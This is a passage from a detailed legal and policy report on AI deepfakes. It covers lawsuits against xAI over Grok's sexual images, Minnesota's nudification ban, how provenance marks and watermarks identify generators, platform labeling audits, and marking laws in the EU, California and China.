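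| Negligence | xAI should have foreseen the abuse | Courts may hesitate to find a duty to strangers over what users request |
| Public nuisance | The images interfered with rights that everyone shares | The injuries look individual |
| Appropriation, and California's likeness statute | xAI used women's likenesses to sell subscriptions | Most images answered a user's request and didn't advertise anything |
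| Defamation | Grok published a false picture of her | She must show that the picture harmed her reputation and that xAI was at fault |

The design claim is the most interesting for future cases. According to the complaint, OpenAI and Google remove sexual material from their training data, and companies commonly filter prompts and scan images before showing them. The complaint also quotes published instructions to Grok stating that, unless told otherwise, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". If these allegations are accurate, xAI would struggle to argue that safer designs were impractical.

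A design claim might also succeed even if Section 230 covers the images. Quinn Emanuel notes that claims about safety features and system design have sometimes gone ahead when claims about publishing would not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after a crash killed their sons. But the harm in *Lemmon* did not come from looking at a picture, and xAI can argue that the class action is about the content of the images, however the plaintiffs' lawyers describe it.

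The plaintiff's simplest argument against Section 230 immunity is that Grok's own account published the images. Users supplied the instructions, but the company made the images and posted them. The maker of an ordinary image generator, which gives a file to a customer who posts it elsewhere, has a better defense.

No court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in a Grok case by early December 2026. The parties have argued mostly about where to hold the case and how to conduct it, including a dispute over pseudonyms. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts, who had also decided *Forrest*, to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that the suit had four plaintiffs by then, one of them a man. xAI said that the three who used X had clicked "Got it" on a notice about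 the terms. The fourth isn't alleged to have used X. Pitts refused both requests on September 28, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Other plaintiffs have had less success in choosing where their case is heard. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a suit over nude images made with Grok.

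Children have sued separately. Three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March, and their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) accuse xAI of profiting partly by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. The suit now has five plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trained Grok further on abusive images Grok had made (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). A British MP has also sued. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

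### Asking a user to pay

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a Grok user it accuses of making sexual images of adults and children. xAI's terms of service require users to indemnify the company, meaning they must cover its losses from their misuse. According to Techdirt, xAI wants Harwood to pay its costs of defending itself against people he allegedly harmed. Techdirt found this odd because Elon Musk had joked about the trend by having Grok put him in a bikini.

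The suit would let xAI try to recover from the user what it owes a victim, but it wouldn't reduce that debt, and few individuals could pay much of it. xAI may also have trouble enforcing the clause. Texas courts generally won't make someone pay for another party's own negligence unless the contract says so expressly and conspicuously. According to PPC Land, a California judge in a separate privacy suit found that Grok's website hadn't given a user reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. Harwood may have signed up differently, though.

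xAI also needs to know who the user is. An indemnity is worth nothing against the person who made the principal's video if they used a false name and a free account.

### Regulators

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies on November 23, 2026. Neither state needs to identify any user. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both rely on consumer protection law and accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that releasing the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. The maximum penalty per willful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so total penalties depend on how the courts count violations. The company answered that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards, which it has since tightened.

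Section 230 is less likely to block a claim that a company broke its own promises, as *Barnes v. Yahoo* showed. But a company that promised nothing would be harder to sue this way, which gives AI developers a reason to say less about safety.

In Europe, regulators first treated Grok as part of a social network. Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act two weeks later. Both concern whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Ofcom said it couldn't use the Online Safety Act to investigate images made with the separate Grok app, because the Act covers chatbots only in some circumstances. Data protection law doesn't have this limit, and it requires a company that turns a person's photograph into a nude to justify using that person's data, no matter who typed the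 prompt. Britain's Information Commissioner and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, opened their own investigations in February.

### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force since August 1, 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" an image, or from doing it for them. Nudifying means adding an intimate body part that the original didn't show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to an identifiable individual. The law also bans advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user, which protects ordinary photo-editing software.

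The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the bill after hearing from three women. The same man, a friend of more than one of them, had nudified photographs of all three and of dozens of others.

Critics object that Minnesota's ban on AI nudification apps is too broad. It uses the definition of "intimate parts" from the state's law on sexual crimes, which includes the inner thigh. It has no exception for consent, art, medicine or news, and it applies even if nobody shares the image. In *nudification* (Masnick and Moody, 2026), a collection of Techdirt posts, Mike Masnick quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who reads the law as forbidding Grok to make an image of her in a bikini at her own request. xAI's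 example was an image of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported xAI's calculation that 100,000 offending images could cost a company $50 billion.

Minnesota legislators had a model for a narrower nudification law in the state's ban on sharing private sexual images. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that ban in *State v. Casillas* (2020) because it required intent and a lack of consent and exempted legitimate uses. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the nudification bill but said the final version failed to balance free speech against victims' remedies.

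The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Grok Imagine is a tool and that any speech comes from its users, not xAI. It argues that the law therefore regulates what a product can do, as a ban on selling lock picks would. It adds that xAI can't defend its users' right to make these images when its own terms forbid them.

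The argument that users alone create the images could hurt the state later, because the new law leaves Section 230 intact and xAI can then say that Section 230 protects it. The brief supports its point with *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a case that a website won under Section 230. Claiming authorship of the images would strengthen xAI's free speech claim but weaken its protection under Section 230.

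### What the judge decided

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. In a two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026), he reasoned that waiting nearly three months after the governor signed the bill suggested that the harm wasn't immediate.

On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm and treated its delay as important evidence of that, writing that the company would have acted sooner if it had truly feared such harm. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", since xAI didn't dispute the state's interest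 in curbing the images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)).

The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether other states could copy the law. Masnick objects that three months is an ordinary time to prepare a constitutional challenge. In February, the appeals court for Minnesota held a delay against a woman challenging the state's law on election deepfakes, but she had waited 16 months to contest it (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). Against Masnick's objection, people challenging Minnesota's new ban on prediction markets, which took effect on the same day, sued within about a week of its signing and got a ruling in time. The second reason doesn't depend on the delay, but it would be much weaker if a court found the law unconstitutional, because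 a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an invalid law.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. So the law affected the product without anyone collecting a penalty.

### Sites built to undress people

The argument about neutral tools is much weaker for a site that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan that a victims' group showed Minnesota legislators, because the site's operator chose the unlawful purpose. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024. By mid-2025, about ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. In its warning letters to such sites, the FTC demanded a removal process for victims but didn't challenge the tools themselves.

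The operators of these tools can be as hard to find as an anonymous poster. When a New Jersey teenager sued over a classmate's use of the app ClothOff, the defendant was a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Lawmakers have started to target the businesses that such operators depend on. A 2025 California law can make companies liable if they keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after a prosecutor has warned them. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a similar move against operators in Texas.

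### When the user can't be found

More than half of victims don't know who targeted them, according to testimony to the Minnesota legislature. For them, the toolmaker may be the only defendant they can find and collect damages from. The toolmaker can also prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, since one filter can stop thousands of images that victims would otherwise have to pursue individually. Suing a toolmaker also doesn't expose anonymous speakers such as the hospital employee, as an unmasking order can.

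This reasoning works best for sexual images. A classifier can recognize nudity, and a developer can block nude images of real people without losing much of value. The principal's video would be much harder to filter. The words alone would not show that she never said them, and the same request might come from a satirist or from the school itself, making a training video with her permission. A developer could refuse to imitate any real person without proof of consent, but that would also block the parody of the mayor. If courts made generators liable for every defamatory clip, companies would probably refuse far more than the law requires, and users could not appeal those refusals to a court.

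Suing also does little about open-weight models, because Stability AI can't add a filter to copies already on other people's computers. The children's suit may show whether a developer is liable for what it failed to remove before release. A strict rule could discourage companies from publishing models at all, and older copies would still circulate. Minnesota's exemption for skilled work doesn't obviously cover someone who downloads such a model and types one sentence.

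A fair rule would probably base liability on whether the developer took reasonable precautions against foreseeable abuse, given how widely it offered the tool and what it knew. That standard would favor the Grok plaintiffs. The principal would have a difficult case, and before suing she would need to find out which company's generator made the video.

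## What provenance marks can identify

If the file carries provenance data, the principal may be able to learn from it which generator made the video. Provenance data is information attached to or embedded in a file that records where the file came from and how it was changed.

Provenance data can identify the tool that produced a file (a generator or camera), the customer account used to produce it, or the person who operated the tool. A victim who wants to sue the maker needs to identify that person, but most marks identify only the tool.

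### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls the records Content Credentials. Under C2PA's specification, they work like this:

1. When a camera takes a photo or a generator makes a video, its software writes a set of statements about the file. One must record what happened, such as "created" or "edited". Another must contain a hash, a code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the part it covers.
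2. The software lists these statements in a document called a claim and signs it with a secret digital key. A certificate vouches for the key, much as one does for a secure website.
3. The software attaches the statements, claim and signature to the file. It can add a time stamp from an independent service.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one as part of the file's history.
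5. Anyone who receives the file can open it in a verification tool, which recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

A file that passes these checks comes with statements from a known signer, and nobody has changed the covered parts since signing. Passing doesn't make the statements true, as C2PA (2025) emphasizes.

The signer of a provenance mark is usually the application, service or device that made or changed the file. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the standard has concentrated on identifying these tools since version 2.0. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an optional statement that lets people prove they control a particular digital identity, but someone faking a principal's voice has no reason to add one.

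Credentials on the principal's video would therefore probably name an AI company and perhaps give a date. They might also include the user's prompt, which the standard lets a generator record, and the prompt would help show who chose the insults.

Signed metadata often gets lost when people share a file, because social media platforms make resized or compressed copies that usually don't carry the original record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a credential "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

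Even a credential that survives may not satisfy a court. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested the security of the C2PA standard and advised against relying on it yet for legal evidence. C2PA-approved verification tools sometimes gave different results for the same image. Dates and locations could be wrong without any warning, and some credentials stopped verifying because a certificate had expired. C2PA addresses expiry with a trusted time stamp, which allows a credential to be verified after its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but say that the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. A plaintiff who finds credentials on a fake should have an expert check them immediately and save the result.

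### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, so it can survive copying that destroys metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented system, Google DeepMind's SynthID. After a model generates an image, one neural network adds the watermark by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Another network can later detect the watermark and read a number stored in it. By October 2025, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames.

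Gowal and colleagues tested the version that Google offers to partner companies on 10,000 photographs, using 30 everyday alterations such as compression, cropping and filters. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average, even under the harshest alterations. It found the mark in 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each alteration varied at random, and in 99.72% when each was at its most severe. The best competing system found the mark in 90.62% and 83.37%.

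These are excellent results, but Google was testing its own product, and mostly against ordinary editing. Someone who wants to remove a mark will try harder. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Detecting a mark is also easier than reading the number in it. The number can be 136 bits long, though 33 bits are enough to give everyone alive a different one. Across the same random alterations, the software read 99.59% of bits correctly. If the errors were spread evenly, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 57% of images. The real figure would be higher if, as is likely, errors cluster in a few badly altered images. A company can also use the spare bits to correct errors. But after the harshest combinations of edits, only 89% of bits were right, and the number would be unreadable without a lot of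 correction.

The number can identify different things, depending on the company. Gowal and colleagues describe using it to distinguish the businesses that share the system. Other researchers have proposed giving each user a number.

The public can now check for some of these marks. Anyone signed in to Gemini can upload a file and ask whether Google's AI made it, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company was adding SynthID to its images and opening its own checking tool. Both now cover audio too, but OpenAI's tool can't check videos, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site. Google has also named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026). The principal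 may therefore have to check with several companies, and she will learn at most which company's tool made the video.

### Matching against stored outputs

An AI company can also identify its own outputs without putting anything in the file. It stores a fingerprint of each output, a compact description of how the image looks or the audio sounds. If someone later asks about a clip, the company computes that clip's fingerprint and searches for the closest match. The search can often match a resized or compressed copy, because the copy still looks or sounds much the same. Only the company can run this search, because only it has the database.

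False matches are the main problem, and they become more common as the database grows. If the chance of a false match with any one stored item were one in a billion, a company with ten billion items would expect about ten false matches per search. C2PA recommends that a person review any credential found this way. Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time, which reduces false matches but adds another deadline for the principal.

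A company that stores outputs may also record which account generated each one. Matching the media to a stored output could then identify the customer for a plaintiff, even if the watermark contains no user number.

### Traces left by the generator

If nobody marked the file or stored a copy, an expert can still look for traces of the system that made it. Speech generators leave different flaws, such as faint buzzes and odd pauses, and a classifier (a program trained on many examples) can learn which flaws each system tends to leave. Software of this kind linked the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs.

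In *FakeMark*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2025) trained a speech watermark to resemble the flaws left by the system that produced the clip, so that the detector could use either the watermark or the flaws if the other was lost. In a test on nine types of speech generator, FakeMark and an ordinary watermark both identified the right type every time on untouched clips.

The difference appeared when the clips went through three kinds of AI-based audio compression. The ordinary watermark's accuracy fell to between 9% and 17%, about the same as guessing. The better version of FakeMark scored 99% on two kinds and 34% on the third. A classifier that used only the traces scored 92%, 92% and 39%, so the traces are useful even without a mark. Background noise also lowered accuracy, to 71% for the better version of FakeMark.

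All nine types had appeared in the training data. A classifier like this can only choose among the systems it was trained on, so it would assign a clip from an unfamiliar generator to the wrong one. The result is a reasonable basis for asking a company to check its records, but it is weak evidence that the company made the clip.

### What platforms keep and show

Marks help ordinary viewers only if platforms read them and display a label. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested whether platforms do this (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried standard marks that the researchers could detect. They uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well, then checked for labels a day later.

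The platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. An earlier audit by the publication Indicator, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found labeling rates of 14% on Instagram, about a third on TikTok and about half on YouTube. That audit tested fewer AI tools, so comparing the two may exaggerate the improvement.

When the researchers then downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. That fits the claim that hidden watermarks last longer than metadata. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to files it had labeled, which would help if someone reposted a clip elsewhere.

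Labeling was worse for fakes already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. They used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which includes realistic scenes with no identifiable person. They counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The sample is also too small to give a rate for any platform as a whole.

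*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper proposing a way to credit AI use, concludes from this audit that a missing label is no reason to think a clip is free of AI. Labels can also be wrong, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for human work mislabeled as AI. YouTube has since let creators remove labels that its own detection system applied, but not those based on more reliable signals. If a platform with no appeal process labeled the hospital employee's genuine recording as AI, the manager could cite the label as evidence that the recording was fake.

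### From the tool to the person

| Technique | What is in the file | Who can read it | After an ordinary upload | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A signed record of the tool and edits | Anyone with a free checking tool | Usually lost | The tool, and a person only if they chose to add their identity |
| Hidden watermark | A signal in the pixels or sound, sometimes with a number | Whoever has the detector | Often survives | The tool, or an account if the number is linked to one |
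| Matching stored outputs | Nothing added | The AI company | Often still works | An account, if the company recorded it |
| Generator traces | Unintended flaws | Experts with a trained classifier | Depends on the compression | Probably the tool |

Suppose a commercial generator made the principal's video and gave it both credentials and a watermark. The platform's copy has lost the credentials, but a public checking tool detects the watermark and identifies the AI company. She now knows which company's generator made the video, but not who used it. The platform may still have the original upload with its credentials, so her preservation letter should ask the platform to keep that file.

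Next, she sends the video to the AI company and asks it to preserve its records. The company may be able to read a user number in the watermark or find the video among its stored outputs. Either could identify the account, but she would normally need a subpoena to get the customer's details.

The account may not identify the person who made the video, because the customer may have used a false name or shared a school's subscription. The plaintiff would then need further subpoenas and supporting evidence, as she would with a social media account. Even if she finds the person who made the video, that person may have made it for someone else, as the magician did with the Biden robocall.

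The search often ends earlier because there is no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* pointed out that OpenAI's marks don't cover images from other companies' tools, and that many of those companies have little incentive to add marks. People who run an open-weight model can leave their output unmarked, and the model's developer has no stored outputs to search. For an unmarked clip, she has only the traces and whatever information the platform has.

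### How much a detected mark proves

As with detectors that use no mark, the reliability of a result depends on what share of the clips are fake. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 clips, 11% are fake, roughly the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their searches. A quarter of those fakes come from generators that use this watermark, a figure chosen only for illustration.

That gives 1,100 fakes, 275 of them marked. At the 99.72% detection rate for severe alterations, the detector catches 274 of the marked fakes. It also wrongly flags about one unmarked fake and about nine of the 8,900 genuine clips (0.1%). So 275 of the 284 flagged clips, or 97%, are synthetic. The next table shows the results for other shares of fakes.

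| Share of clips that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Chance that a flagged clip is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,250 | 5 | 99.6% |
| 11% | 275 | 9 | 97% |
| 1% | 25 | 10 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2 or 3 | 10 | 20% |

A platform that scans every upload may be near the bottom of this table. The principal is probably near the top, since she has sworn that the video is fake and few people would swear that about a genuine recording. Nobody knows the true share in either case.

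In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. The first three rows exceed that threshold, so a detected watermark and a sworn denial should easily support falsity when she asks a court to unmask the poster. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even at a 97% probability that a flagged clip is synthetic, about one flagged clip in 30 would be genuine, so prosecutors would need other evidence as well.

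A judge would also want to know whether the error rates apply to this clip, since Google measured them on still photographs. If the false-positive rate for a heavily compressed video were 1% instead of 0.1%, the 97% would drop to 76%. Someone from the company, or an independent expert, would probably have to explain this to the court, as draft Rule 707 would require for other AI output.

The calculation covers only accidental errors. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine recording by adding a company's watermark to it, which is one of the attacks Gowal and colleagues try to prevent. They suggest requiring both a valid watermark and a match among the company's stored outputs. That would protect the hospital employee, because the AI company never generated the recording and should have no copy of it. It would also remove most accidental errors if the two methods fail independently.

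Finding no mark proves much less than finding one. If 11% of clips are synthetic, about 8.5% of the clips the detector doesn't flag are synthetic too, because most synthetic clips never had the watermark. OpenAI's tool sensibly gives no verdict when it finds no mark. A poster who argues that the principal's video must be real because no detector flagged it has a very weak argument.

### Marks that identify a user

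If every generator put a user number in its output, identifying the user would not require a search for a match. But anyone with the detector and the customer list could also identify satirists and whistleblowers who used the tool. Readers of an unsigned leaflet can't identify its printer this way. Such a list would carry the same dangers as real-name registration.

A misread number could also lead to a false accusation. If a company numbers its customers consecutively, one wrong bit may identify a different customer. With 136 bits, the company could space the numbers so far apart that a misread one would almost never belong to anyone.

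It would be safer for a company to give each file a random number and keep a separate record of which account made it. The mark would then mean nothing to an outsider, and the company could delete the record after a fixed period. Watermarks used with Content Credentials are already similar, since they contain an identifier for looking up the file's record. But C2PA allows many databases and leaves privacy rules to whoever runs each one.

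Judges would also have to protect the AI company's customer records, because a subpoena for them can unmask someone who anonymously satirizes a mayor, just as a subpoena to the platform can. The same test should apply to both subpoenas, and the AI company should notify the customer before it complies.

Signed metadata can also identify people who record real events. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, notes that it can include the precise location of a recording and details about its creator. Even without those details, the certificate can identify the signer. If a phone uses one certificate for everything, anyone can tell that two files came from the same phone. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each file. The authority that issued the certificates can still link the files.

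A signature that would help the hospital employee prove the recording is genuine could also help someone trace the phone. Paquin has built prototypes that might solve this problem. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that would let the employee prove that a trusted authority had certified the signer and that nobody had altered the recording, without revealing which certificate the phone had used. Current verification tools can't read these proofs. Until they can, the employee could give the signed original to a lawyer and publish a copy without the credentials.

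## Laws that require provenance marks

Until recently, AI companies could mostly decide whether to mark what their tools made. China has required marks since September 2025, and the EU and California since August 2026. If a large commercial generator made the principal's video after these rules took effect, the file should have had a mark when it left the tool. In all three places the mark describes the tool, so she would still need other records to find the person who used it.

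| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that offer AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it, and provide a way to check | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organizations using AI professionally | Openly disclose that a deepfake is artificial | August 2, 2026 | Same |
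| California, generators | Companies whose image, video or audio generators have over a million monthly users | Embed hidden data about the system, offer users a visible label, and provide a free checking tool | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| California, large platforms | Social networks, search engines and similar services with over two million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show it to users and avoid stripping it | January 1, 2027 | Same |
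| California, cameras and phones | Manufacturers | Record the maker, model and time by default, and let users turn this off | Devices first produced for sale from January 1, 2028 | Same |
| China's labeling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, and declare synthetic posts | September 1, 2025 | No fixed fine; penalties come from other laws |

### The EU's AI Act

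Article 50 of the AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which offer AI systems under their own names, and deployers, which decide how to use those systems. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. Deployers must tell viewers when content is a deepfake, usually with a visible label.

The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media as an example of exempt users. Whoever posted the principal's video therefore probably had no duty to label it. If the satirist behind "City Hall Follies" regularly earns money from the account, however, they count as a professional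 and must disclose. Article 50 allows obvious satire a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, but it is odd that the rule would apply to the satirist and not to someone trying to ruin a principal's career.

Platforms that only distribute other people's content aren't deployers under the EU AI Act. The European Commission strongly encourages them to keep the marks on files that users upload, but Article 50 of the Act doesn't require it.

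Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, confirmed in July that the code was adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). For most images, audio and video, signatories must combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. They must also make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The principal could then check her video without trying every company's tool.

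The code does less to help find the user. Companies can choose whether to log or fingerprint their outputs, although those records could lead the principal to an account. The code also encourages signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata, according to a summary by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's marking rule against companies that build a generator on their own general-purpose model, such as Google or OpenAI, and national authorities handle most others. The Act's 2026 amendments let the Office order a company to retain data needed to assess compliance. But the Office can use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, so a victim couldn't get the name of a company's customer this way.

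### Text watermarks

Article 50 also covers text, which matters to people attacked in anonymous AI-generated posts. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. The watermark chooses among them using a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of the usual random number. The text looks the same to readers, but someone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern more often than chance would explain.

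The test needs enough text to work, so the code of practice exempts passages under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Critics argued that influencing word choices must make the writing worse. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, their organization or the chat. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and a complete rewrite removes it. Victims can't check for the watermark themselves because Anthropic has so far limited the detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, along with some business customers.

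### System data and personal data in California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. Governor Newsom signed an amendment, AB 853, on October 13, 2025. The amendment delayed the Act's start to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). Unlike the EU's rules, the Act's marking duties don't cover text.

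The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) distinguishes system provenance data from personal provenance data. System provenance data describe the type of device, system or service that made a file, or the file's authenticity, and can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. Personal provenance data contain personal information, or unique details of a device, system or service that could reasonably be associated with a particular user.

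A company's checking tool must report any system data it finds but must not reveal personal data. The company also can't keep personal data from files that people submit to the tool. So if the principal uploaded the original file, she could learn which company's system made the video and when, but not the customer's account name, even if the file contained it.

This prevents anyone with a copy of a file from using a public tool to identify its maker. Otherwise, the mayor could identify the satirist by uploading the parody, before a judge had looked at her claim. The Act doesn't prevent a company from keeping customer records or answering a subpoena, so the principal could still get the name through a court.

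The hidden data must also include a unique identifier. If the company records which account received each identifier, it can find the customer when a court orders it to, but the Act doesn't require it to keep that record. The date and time may be more useful to the principal, because she can ask the company to search its logs for that moment and compare the result with the platform's login records.

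California's legislature was mainly concerned with whether people can trust what they see. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) opens its analysis of AB 853 by noting that recordings can be powerful evidence of the truth and that fakes used to be relatively easy to detect. A law that addresses this concern needs to identify the tool but has little reason to identify the user.

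### China's labeling measures

China's rules followed a well-known case of voice cloning. In fake clips, the cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, complained about traffic and holiday schedules and sometimes used vulgar insults. The clips drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

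The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label marks the content as synthetic and records the service's name or code and a reference number for the content.

China's measures require platforms to check uploads for hidden labels and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, which the EU doesn't require of people acting privately. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools to do so (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*, 2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that companies including DeepSeek and Douyin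 had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools by early September 2025.

Neither China nor California requires a hidden label to name the user. But China requires companies that offer deepfake tools to verify their users, so a label's reference number can lead to a verified identity if the company has logged that number. A user can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the service must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months, according to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

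This would help the principal, who could ask a Chinese court for a verified name. It would also help an official trying to identify the person who satirized the mayor. California makes it harder for victims to identify creators, partly to avoid giving officials that power.

### Other laws of 2026

India's amended IT Rules require labels and, where feasible, a unique identifier in synthetic media. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell people when content is AI-generated. Its fines go up to 30 million won (around $20,000), but the government promised not to impose them for at least a year. In New York, advertisers have had to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, but the law covers only performers who don't resemble an identifiable person.

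The EU has also gone beyond requiring marks on sexual images. On December 2, 2026, it began to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers a general-purpose generator if such images are a reasonably foreseeable result and the company hasn't built in adequate safeguards. This test is close to the reasonable-precautions standard that would favor the plaintiffs in the Grok cases, but regulators enforce it.

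The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing them. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. The order specifically mentions laws that compel disclosures in ways that violate the First Amendment, and companies could argue that California's Act does this. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026.

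### Who can avoid a mark

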